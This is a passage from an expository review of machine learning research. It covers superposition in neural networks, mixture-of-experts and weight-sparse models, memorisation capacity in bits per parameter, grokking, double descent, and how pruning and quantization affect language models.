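The smallest network has only four activations to tell 100 categories apart. Splitting its neurons added 18 percentage points, compared with less than one point for networks with 32 or more neurons. Splitting also helped more when there were more categories. With 25 neurons, a random split added 0.15 points for 40 categories and 0.93 for 100. Both patterns are consistent with extra neurons helping most when a network is narrow for its task.

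Kong and colleagues use the control to argue that the benefit comes from dividing up the inputs, not from the extra neurons alone. That doesn't fit the smallest network, where the control did just as well. With 8 or 16 neurons, the control achieved most of the gain, and it did worse than the original only with 32 or more. Missing connections could explain that lower accuracy without any role for collisions, because with two copies, about a quarter of a neuron's original connections go to neither copy, while another quarter go to both.

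A few of the largest gains also reflect failed training. When Kong and colleagues trained an image-processing network together with the classifier, the version with four neurons stayed at 1% accuracy, which is chance level, while an informed split reached 31%. They did not apply their method to transformers.

### Running only part of the network

Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that superposition loses much of its advantage if a network does arithmetic only for active features. A mixture-of-experts model partly meets this condition, because a small component, the router, selects which blocks of neurons, or experts, to run on each input. Such models should therefore need less superposition.

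Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this prediction on toy models in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. Their dense network, which ran in full on every input, compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. They compared it with three mixtures of experts that also had 20 dimensions in total: four experts with five dimensions each, ten with two, and twenty with one. The router ran about a quarter of the experts on each input.

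The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and the number fell with more experts. The mixtures tended to represent only about as many features as they had dimensions. The dense network also had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, and the gap shrank as the number of experts grew.

Less superposition thus went with a slightly higher loss, but the comparison is uneven in two ways. Each mixture used only four or five dimensions on any one input, while the dense network used all 20. On the other hand, the mixtures had more parameters in total, since the comparison matched only the 2,000 weights between features and dimensions. Each expert also had 100 biases and 100 router weights. With 20 experts, these add 4,000 parameters, while the dense network's biases add only 100. The extra parameters may partly explain why the loss gap shrank.

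Holding the total number of dimensions fixed is also a strict test of the prediction. The original argument was that a network could have more neurons if it ran only the ones it needed, but these mixtures had no more dimensions than the dense network. Chaudhari and colleagues tested something closer to that argument in a second set of experiments. They made each expert as large as the whole dense network, ran one expert at a time, and increased the number of experts. These networks had only two or three features. With more experts, the average loss fell, and some experts had much less superposition than the dense network. The sharp boundaries between dropping, sharing and separating features also became gradual.

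In principle, enough experts could eliminate superposition. If at most five features are present at once, a network could have one five-dimensional expert for every possible set of five features. The router would pick the matching expert, which would represent its features without overlap. With 100 features, this would require about 75 million experts. The experts would do very little arithmetic on each input, but the network would need an impractical number of parameters.

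Chaudhari and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to large language models, where the features are unknown and routing is more complicated.

### Networks with very few connections

Gao and colleagues limited connections directly in the weight-sparse transformers described earlier, which they trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every weight matrix to zero, and they tightened this limit gradually over about the first half of training.

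To measure how tangled the models were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations. In one, it has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. They then counted the circuit's connections. At equal loss on ordinary code, circuits in weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models.

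The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model uses it.

At a fixed model size, sparser weights made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Gao and colleagues then made models wider while keeping the numbers of non-zero weights and layers fixed. This reduced both the loss and the size of the circuits. In the wider models, each neuron had fewer connections on average, as in Kong and colleagues' experiments.

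The extra width lets a sparse network hold more bits even though the number of non-zero weights stays fixed, because the positions of those weights also have to be recorded. Gao and colleagues estimate that this takes a number of bits proportional to $P \log N$, where $P$ is the number of non-zero weights and $N$ is the number of places where a weight could be. Making $N$ ten times larger adds about 3.3 bits per non-zero weight.

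Gao and colleagues also limited the share of non-zero activations, and they found that some activation sparsity made circuits smaller, so weight sparsity may not explain the whole difference from dense models. The sparse models still had some polysemantic neurons, especially in circuits for harder tasks. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may be useful even in these models, or that much greater width would remove it.

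The factor of 16 also depends on how researchers search for circuits. In the forum post *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Weight-sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a less consistent advantage on the third. But the search could also find circuits that the model doesn't use. In a nonsense task, the model had to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with over 95% accuracy, although there was no reason for the model to have learned the task. The circuit for the equivalent task with "he" and "she" had about 10 components.

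Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, but draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training itself. Drori also set the deleted components to zero instead of freezing them at their average, which may have made the problem worse. Dense models may also be less tangled than the comparison suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that computations in ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders.

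Studying one weight at a time avoids the search for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single weights to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". The researchers tested each rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

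| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, weight-sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, weight-sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters, dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, so the dense model has about 50 times as many non-zero weights. By these percentages, the dense model has roughly eight times as many weights with a reliable rule, but its weights without one far outnumber them. Weights in the sparse models also tend to have larger individual effects, which makes rules easier to find and test. A rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

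This clarity requires 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, as mentioned earlier. Gao and colleagues note that on the H100, a widely used graphics processor, the units built for dense blocks of numbers can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Computations with scattered non-zero weights usually can't use these units. Many neurons also became permanently inactive during training. Gao and colleagues think that better methods could reduce the extra computation, but that sparse models can never run as efficiently as dense ones.

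### Counting features with entropy

The studies so far changed the network's structure. One can also keep the structure and change the training, but then one needs a way to measure sharing without knowing the features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

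$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the activation is spread. Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one feature has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is only about 2.6.

Bereska and colleagues divide $F$ by the number of neurons and treat a result above 1 as superposition. They describe $F$ as the minimum number of neurons that could represent the features without interference. But the four unequal features in the example need four dimensions for their directions to be at right angles. Three neurons would have to store them in superposition, yet the measure gives 0.85, which is below the threshold. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing similar networks than to deciding whether a network has superposition. Bereska and colleagues also recommend comparisons over absolute counts.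 In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated directly from the weights.

Bereska and colleagues first used their measure to study dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. The networks had 16 to 128 neurons and had to work out whether certain groups of four binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. Increasing dropout steadily reduced the effective number of features, by up to 50%, and most sharply in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that dropout encourages networks to store each feature on several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. Dropout can thus make neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition. But accuracy also fell, so some features may be missing because the networks learned less.

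Adversarial training had more varied effects. It trains a network on inputs slightly altered to make it fail, so that the network becomes harder to fool. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that interference makes networks easier to fool. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers of different widths, with tasks of different difficulty.

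When networks had plenty of capacity for the task, adversarial training increased the effective number of features, at most doubling it in tasks with two categories. When capacity was scarce, adversarial training reduced the number by up to 60% in some tasks with ten categories. Networks with a single layer of eight neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained features even on tasks with ten categories. In ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, the early layers lost up to half their features and the late layers gained up to four times as many. At a quarter of the normal width, the late layers no longer gained features.

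One explanation is that resisting attacks takes extra features, which only a wide network can add. If so, a narrow network responds to adversarial training by dropping features instead of packing in more. But widening these networks also gave them more weights, so the experiments don't show whether width or the number of weights was the limit. In a few cases, mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them, which remains unexplained.

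Bereska and colleagues also reduced width directly, in transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. As they removed dimensions, the effective number of features per neuron rose to about 1 and stayed there. With still fewer dimensions, the networks lost features and eventually failed at the task. Bereska and colleagues think the number stopped rising because these tasks use most of their features on every input. In the toy models, too, a shortage of dimensions led features to share them only when the features were sparse.

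### Why limits on width and connections have different effects

The interventions hold different things fixed, so their results don't measure a single effect.

| Change | Held fixed | Effect on representation | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split neurons | non-zero weights | fewer features compete for each neuron | higher accuracy, mostly in narrow networks |
| Divide a layer into experts | total dimensions | fewer features per dimension | slightly higher loss |
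| Widen a weight-sparse transformer | non-zero weights, layers | smaller circuits | lower loss |
| Add dropout | network size | fewer effective features | lower accuracy |
| Add adversarial training | network size | more effective features if capacity is ample, fewer if it is scarce | harder to fool |

Splitting neurons and widening weight-sparse transformers are the most informative about width, because both add neurons while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed. If a layer has $m$ neurons with $c$ non-zero incoming weights each, its budget of incoming weights is

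$$P = m\,c.$$

A limit on width encourages features to share neurons. When $m$ is small and $c$ is large, the layer can represent many features only if they share neurons, and each neuron can combine many inputs. A limit on connections discourages sharing, because when $c$ is small and $m$ is large, each neuron receives too few inputs to respond to many unrelated features, and there are enough neurons for more features to have their own.

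Sharing neurons can require more connections. In the earlier example with a million logical ANDs, dedicated neurons needed two million non-zero weights, while shared neurons would need at least about 20 million. Dedicated neurons are therefore more efficient when non-zero weights are scarce and neurons are plentiful. Weight decay also reduced superposition in the toy models, but it did so by removing rare features rather than giving them dedicated neurons.

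A limit on connections can also be too tight. A neuron with two inputs can't by itself detect a group of four. Gao and colleagues' models had a higher loss when their weights became sparser without an increase in width.

This trade isn't possible in ordinary networks, because every neuron in a layer connects to every input. A layer with 1,000 inputs and a million weights has 1,000 neurons, so limiting its parameters also limits its width, which can encourage features to share neurons. This dense wiring is popular because current hardware runs it so fast. On hardware that handled scattered connections equally well, the same million non-zero weights could support 100,000 neurons with ten connections each, and a limit on parameters would put much less pressure on features to share neurons.

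## Do language models fill their parameters, and what do they do when these are full?

A trained network may use only a fraction of the bits its weights could store. A network can keep memorising training examples one by one until it runs out of capacity, after which it can improve only by storing something more compact, such as a general rule. The argument that resource limits produce efficient codes therefore depends partly on how much of their capacity networks use.

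### How to count memorised bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity in bits by training small transformers on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying each token takes $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits, so a string contains 704 bits. The strings are independent of each other, so a model can predict them only by memorising them.

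If a model gives probability $q$ to the correct token, a standard compression method needs about $-\log_2 q$ bits to record that token. The number of memorised bits is the saving compared with blind guessing, added up over all tokens in the training data:

$$M = \sum_t (11 + \log_2 q_t).$$

For example, if a model gives each correct token in a string a probability of one half, it can encode the string in 64 bits instead of 704, so it has memorised 640 bits.

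The researchers trained each model on larger and larger collections of strings. Models memorised small collections completely, but as the collections grew, the total amount they memorised levelled off at a maximum, which was the model's capacity. In models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters can therefore memorise about 5,100 of these strings.

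At the same rate, a model with a billion parameters could memorise 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. Its weights take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the memorised data would equal about 22% of that. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the capacity test was fifty times smaller. Morris and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but only to test whether an outsider could tell which texts a model had trained on.

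Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity by only about 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The bits that don't hold memorised data may still be useful, since training may need fine precision to make small adjustments. The measured capacity is a lower bound, because better training might find weights that store more.

### Why facts give a lower figure

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) arrived at an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter. They trained models on biographies of invented people and counted only the information in the facts. A birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities, so it needs about 16 bits. The birth city, university, subject and employer together need another 31 bits, and the city of work adds none because it follows from the employer. The name and pronoun bring the total to about 55 bits per person in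 a collection of a million, although each biography is about 50 words long. At 2 bits per parameter, each person needs about 27 parameters.

Part of the difference from 3.6 arises because the two measures count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li vary the wording of the biographies, so a model also has to learn how English sentences express facts, which their measure leaves out. In the experiments on random strings, every memorised bit counts.

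How much a model stores also depends on how often it sees each fact. Models reached 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues trained for much longer, so a model trained on 16,000 strings saw each one about 128,000 times.

These differences may not explain the whole gap. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained models on random three-token facts, such as "Paris", "capital of" and "France", with no sentences to interpret. Each fact appeared up to 40,000 times. The researchers looked for the narrowest model that could recall every fact. In their larger experiments, these models still stored only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. Requiring perfect recall may lower the figure, since Morris and colleagues also count partly memorised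 strings.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found an even lower figure for two-layer transformers that memorised random answers to short questions.

| Study | What the model memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random strings | about 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts in biographies, 1,000 appearances each | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts in biographies, 100 appearances each | about 1 |
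| Basareh and colleagues | random three-token facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | random answers to short questions | 0.785 |

Bits per parameter is therefore not a constant of nature. It depends on the material, the architecture and the training.

The experiments of Basareh and colleagues also show why it matters whether one counts width or parameters. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. A width of about 19 was enough, and across all dataset sizes the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The model needed so little width because each new entity also added a row of weights to its vocabulary table, which held 99% of the roughly 320,000 parameters.

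### Estimating a model's size from the facts it recalls

If facts take up parameters, the number of facts a model recalls should indicate its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 questions, many about obscure matters such as the year a museum opened. Across 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to accuracy.

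Li then reversed the calculation to estimate the sizes of models whose developers don't disclose them. The estimates are rough, with a 90% range that extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, is estimated at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Refusals also distort the results. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to about 0.24 trillion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to the later model declining to answer more often.

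In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number active on each token. This suggests that the capacity to store facts depends on all the weights, including those a given input doesn't use.

Models of the same size also recalled hardly more facts in 2026 than in 2023. Their accuracy rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On reasoning tests, models of a given size do better each year, and if fact recall had followed that trend, accuracy would have risen about ten times as fast. We would expect so little improvement if models had little room left for facts.

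But a model can also fail to recall a fact because the fact appeared too rarely in training. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much useless text. The useless text reduced the useful knowledge that models stored by a factor of about 20 when each useful fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of about 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times. The number of parameters was the same in both cases, so missing facts don't show that a model is full.

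### When text no longer fits

Once a network is full, it can memorise new random strings only by forgetting others. Ordinary text contains patterns, so a network that can't memorise every passage can still improve by learning what the passages have in common.

To separate the two, Morris and colleagues compared each model with a reference model that had learned from much more text. They counted bits as memorised only where the smaller model predicted a training passage better than the reference model did. As they enlarged the training set, the number of memorised bits rose until it neared the model's capacity, and then fell. Loss on unseen text began to improve at about the same point, roughly 100,000 passages of 64 tokens.

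With the largest training sets, models completed passages from their training text about as often as unseen passages, so most of these completions probably came from general patterns. Unusual passages were an exception. One model with 20 million parameters could reproduce an entire Japanese passage from a single token.

Morris and colleagues mention the theory that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to general rules. Their results fit this theory but don't establish it. A larger training set exceeds a model's capacity, but it also contains more evidence about the general patterns of language, so generalisation might improve even if the model had enough capacity. The fall in memorised bits also depends partly on how memorisation is measured. When a small model is trained on more text, it does worse than the larger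 reference model at predicting more of the passages, and those passages no longer count towards the total.

Basareh and colleagues test this more directly by comparing random facts with facts that follow a rule. In one dataset, every relation worked both ways, so if Anna is Ben's sibling, Ben is Anna's. A model that learns this rule needs to store only half the facts. In datasets of 360 facts or more, models could learn the regular facts with less width than the random ones.

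However, this advantage appeared only after a thorough search for good training settings, including the strength of weight decay. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, regular facts needed as much width as random ones. So training doesn't necessarily find a general rule, even when limited space favors one.

Commercial language models have far more training data than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is about 29 billion bits. Even if only one bit per token couldn't be predicted from general patterns, the training text would contain about 500 times as much information as the model could hold. The model may still have unused capacity if most passages appear too rarely for it to store them.

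### Double descent

If networks generalised mainly because their capacity is limited, very large networks should generalise badly. Traditional statistical theory similarly predicts that as a model grows, its error on unseen data will first fall, because the model can capture more of the real pattern, and then rise, because it also fits noise in the training data.

A neural network's error on unseen data often peaks when the network is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then falls again as the network gets larger. Researchers call this double descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a model at the peak has barely enough freedom to fit the data, which makes it extremely sensitive to noise.

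Fitting a curve to ten noisy points illustrates the problem. With ten adjustable numbers, only one curve passes through all ten points, and it may swing wildly between them. With a hundred adjustable numbers, many curves pass through the points, and we can use a good selection rule to pick a smoother one.

Morris and colleagues varied the amount of training data while keeping the model's capacity fixed. Error peaked when the data contained about as many bits as the model could hold, and fell once there was more data than that. Limited capacity might explain this improvement, but it can't explain why error also falls when a network grows far beyond the size it needs to fit its data.

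The peak depends on which of the possible solutions training finds, as well as on capacity. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, compared ordinary training with a method that averages the predictions of many different settings of the weights. The averaged predictions showed no pronounced peak. On data with random labels, the loss at the peak was about four times as high with ordinary training as with averaging. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found no peak for simple networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits from correct labels. Incorrect labels generally made the peak stronger.

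### Grokking and the price of large weights

Morris and colleagues also use the word "grokking" for the start of generalisation once the training data exceed the model's capacity. The word usually describes a change over the course of training on a fixed dataset. The network first answers every training example correctly but fails on new ones, and much later begins to answer the new ones correctly too.

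Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied this with addition modulo 113. This means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113 (so 100 and 20 give 7). A network can memorise the answers or learn a rule that works for all pairs. The researchers suggest that it learns a memorising circuit quickly and a general one slowly, and that weight decay then gradually replaces the memorising circuit because the general one can give equally confident answers with smaller weights.

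The advantage of the general circuit depends on the number of examples. In a simplified version of the argument, memorising each example adds $c$ to the sum of the squared weights, while the rule adds $G$ regardless of how many examples there are. With $D$ examples, the rule is cheaper when

$$cD > G, \quad \text{or} \quad D > \frac{G}{c}.$$

Below this critical size, memorising takes smaller weights than learning the rule. Varma and colleagues confirmed that networks needed larger weights to memorise more random answers, but networks that had learned the rule did not need larger weights to handle more examples.

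They also correctly predicted that a network could lose the rule. They took networks that had learned it and continued training them on a small part of the data. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero. The critical size, below which this happened, didn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as they had also predicted. In another experiment, at least 6 of 200 networks trained near the critical size ended with only partial accuracy on new pairs.

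In this account, the scarce resource is the total size of the weights. Penalising large weights can favour a general rule even if the network has enough parameters to memorise every example.

But weight decay isn't the only possible cause. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on similar tasks without weight decay, in networks whose weights grew throughout training. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that such cases make their account incomplete. They suspect that training by small steps can itself favour the general circuit.

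### A race between memorising and learning the rule

Song and Ye tested the effect of capacity by holding the dataset fixed and changing the model's size. Their task was division modulo a prime, with half of all possible questions in the training set. For the prime 113, memorising the 6,328 training answers takes about 43,000 bits. At their measured rate of 0.785 bits per parameter, this requires about 55,000 parameters.

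For several primes, the smallest successful models were slightly too small to memorise the data. But larger models, with estimated capacities well above what memorising required, also generalised without delay. If models learned the rule only because they lacked room to memorise the data, these larger models should have memorised it first and generalised only after a delay.

Grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than learning the rule. To compare the two speeds, Song and Ye measured how long each model took to memorise an equal amount of random data. If $f$ is the share of its capacity that the data would fill, the number of passes through the data was approximately

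$$T_{\text{mem}} = 12\,e^{11.1 f}.$$

Filling half the capacity took about 85 times as many passes as filling a tenth. A small model memorises so slowly that it can learn the rule first, whereas a larger model memorises quickly and learns the rule later, which is called grokking. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed model sizes at which grokking began had a rank correlation of 0.988, although the observed sizes were typically about a third smaller than predicted.

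Limited capacity can thus encourage a network to learn general rules before it is full, because memorising slows gradually as the available room shrinks. Song and Ye tested only small transformers on arithmetic, and they haven't shown that memorising and learning general rules compete in the same way in language models.

### Why oversized networks also find simple rules

Networks with ample capacity still find general rules, which a shortage of capacity can't explain. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) proposes that simple functions have an advantage before training begins, because far more weight settings produce a given simple function than a given complex one.

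Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested this idea on networks with ten layers of 40 neurons, or about 15,000 weights. The networks took seven binary digits as input and gave one as output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a list of 128 outputs describes any function, and there are $2^{128}$ possible functions. Mingard and colleagues measured a function's complexity $K$ by the compressed size of its list of outputs, so a function that always gives zero has a very low $K$.

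They then set the weights at random 100 million times, without any training. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, while the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. The product is

$$2^K \cdot 2^{-K} = 1,$$

so every level of complexity was about equally likely. If one instead picked functions at random, nearly all of them would be complex.

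Next, Mingard and colleagues trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. $2^{64}$ functions fit this training data perfectly, and one picked at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The trained networks did much better when the target function was simple. When the researchers weakened the bias towards simplicity by starting with larger random weights, the networks did worse on simple targets. The number of weights was the same, so parameter count can't explain this result.

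The preference seems to come largely from the architecture and the starting weights. Mingard and colleagues predicted quite accurately how complex the trained networks' functions would be by combining the probabilities from random weights with the training data. But the preference helps only if the data follow simple rules. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) predicts that it will worsen generalisation on more random data.

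### A hard limit or a preference?

Mingard and colleagues also compared this preference with a hard limit, discarding every solution above a maximum complexity. If the maximum was below the target's complexity, the remaining solutions usually couldn't fit the training data. Error on unseen inputs was lowest when the maximum equaled the target's complexity. As the maximum rose further, error increased steadily for a learner that chose at random but barely changed for the networks with a strong preference for simple functions.

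A hard limit therefore works well only if its size suits the task, whereas a preference for simple functions doesn't need to be adjusted to the task. The experiment limited the complexity of the function, which is only analogous to a limit on parameters. Limited capacity and a preference for simple functions may both affect language models, since their training data far exceed their capacity and their architecture may favour simple functions. Existing measurements don't show how much each contributes.

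A tight limit on bits also forces a network to store its rule compactly in its weights, whereas a preference for simple functions does not. A large network can find a simple rule and still represent it wastefully. The networks of Mingard and colleagues, for example, use about 15,000 weights to compute functions that can be written down in 128 bits.

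## How much of a trained network can be removed or coarsened without harm?

Engineers often shrink a language model after training to save memory or speed it up. If the model works almost as well with half its weights, it apparently didn't need all of them. Compression could therefore show whether a real network is short of capacity, even though nobody can list its features. But each method of compression saves a different resource, and a small average loss of quality can hide much larger losses on particular tasks.

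### What each method removes

Pruning deletes parts of a trained network. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network. The simplest rule removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, another rule, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products, since a small weight on a strong input can matter more than a large weight on a weak one. Structured pruning deletes whole neurons or layers, which leaves a smaller dense network that runs faster on ordinary hardware.

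Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. In the simplest version, each weight is rounded to a whole number times a shared step size. With 4 bits, the whole numbers run from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the step is 0.1, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Removing a bit roughly doubles the step.

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one, the teacher. The student is often a pruned copy of the teacher, in which case distillation can adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones.

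Frankle and Carbin's 2019 lottery-ticket hypothesis popularized the idea that networks have spare weights. It holds that a sparse subnetwork inside a dense model can perform as well as the full model (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026, *How Pruning Reshapes Features*). Frankle and Carbin found such subnetworks by pruning small trained image classifiers, resetting the remaining weights to their initial values and retraining them.

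### How far current models shrink

In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compressed several language models and measured how much of the original score each one kept. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta:

| Compression | Knowledge kept (%) | Reasoning kept (%) | Instruction following kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights (AWQ method) | 99.8 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
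| 4-bit weights (GPTQ method) | 99.9 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
| Half of single weights removed (Wanda) | 83.7 | 40.2 | 73.0 |
| Narrower layers, then distillation | 95.1 | 61.4 | 44.7 |
| Half the layers, then distillation | 92.3 | 47.0 | 49.4 |

The original model stores each weight with 16 bits. Removing half the weights leaves an average of 8 bits per original weight, plus about 1 bit to record whether each weight was kept. The 4-bit models store less than half as much and perform far better than the pruned one, so this model tolerates losing precision better than losing weights. Four bits is close to the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues' models could memorise, though this may be a coincidence.

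The same compression harms some models much more than others. After the pruning method Wanda removed half of each model's weights, Llama-3.1-8B kept 25% of its original score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, while the similarly sized Qwen-2.5-7B kept 87%. Larger models usually lose less accuracy from the same compression. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that at 50% structured pruning, average accuracy fell from 72% to 66% in a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, but from 65% to 48% in one with 4 billion.

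When compression fails, the cause may be the method. According to *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), methods that round each weight separately reduce models to near-random accuracy at 2 bits. The best 2-bit model kept 90% of the original question-answering accuracy by using a codebook, which replaces each small group of weights with the closest entry in a shared list. Many studies have found that pruning damage rises sharply once 50% to 70% of the weights are removed. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) attributes part of this apparent limit to quick pruning methods. Removing weights gradually, with better estimates of their importance, gave better results at every pruning level tested from 70% to 99%.

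### Does longer training use up the spare precision?

If training gradually fills the weights with information, rounding should do more damage to models that have trained for longer. Two studies from 2024 found this pattern. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) analysed more than 1,500 quantized versions of Pythia models, saved at different points in training. The models had 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The increase in loss from quantization approximately followed

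$$\Delta L = 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.525}}{N^{0.226}\,b^{5.5}},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $b$ the number of bits per weight. (A separate fit for training tokens alone gave a power of 0.53.) Ten times as many tokens more than triples the damage, while ten times as many parameters reduces it by about 40%. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies it by almost five.

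Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 smaller models and found that the damage from quantization depended roughly on the number of training tokens per parameter. Beyond a certain amount of training, more data made the quantized model worse even as the original kept improving. They suggest that models compress more information into their weights as they see more data, so changing the weights does more harm.

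The Pythia study describes how this might happen. Early in training, weights change a lot between saved versions, so the model can't depend on their exact values. Later, many weights change only in the third or fourth decimal place, and rounding can erase these adjustments. The study therefore proposes using the damage from quantization to measure how fully trained a model is. By this measure, a model with 70 billion parameters would need to train on more than 17 trillion tokens before 4-bit rounding raised its loss by 0.2.

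The constants in the formula may not hold for other models. Kumar and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B had about 2,000 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the Pythia formula predicts that 4-bit rounding would raise the loss by about 0.4, which would lower the probability of the correct token by about a third. But the 4-bit Llama models in the table have almost unchanged knowledge scores, which is hard to reconcile with so large an increase in loss.

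Pruning results also fit the idea that weights fill up with information as training data increases. Removing half the weights with Wanda pruning raised the loss of Llama-2-13B by about 0.19 and that of Llama-3-8B, which had far more training data per parameter, by about 0.43. These figures come from perplexities (the exponential of average loss) in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025). Llama-3-8B is also smaller and has a different vocabulary, which may explain part of the difference.

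### Fragile weights or full weights?

Another explanation is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step and is usually reduced towards the end of training. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) tracked quantization damage over the training of released models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, damage rose early in training, stayed roughly constant for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was fixed, and rose sharply only when the learning rate fell.

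They then trained their own 160-million-parameter models on 10 to 100 billion tokens, holding the learning rate constant until a final period of decay. Damage was similar across this range of data. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' analysis with its original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually, damage again grew with the amount of data. With their own schedule, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter one.

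The shape of the loss around the trained weights may explain this. Near a minimum, moving the weights by small amounts $\delta_i$ along the main directions of curvature raises the loss by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i c_i\,\delta_i^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured a sharp rise in curvature as the learning rate fell. The same rounding error then does more harm, even if the model has hardly learned anything new.

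High curvature and full weights are partly the same thing, since weights in a sharp minimum take more bits to specify. But Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that different learning rates could produce similar losses and still lead to different amounts of quantization damage, so the damage is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

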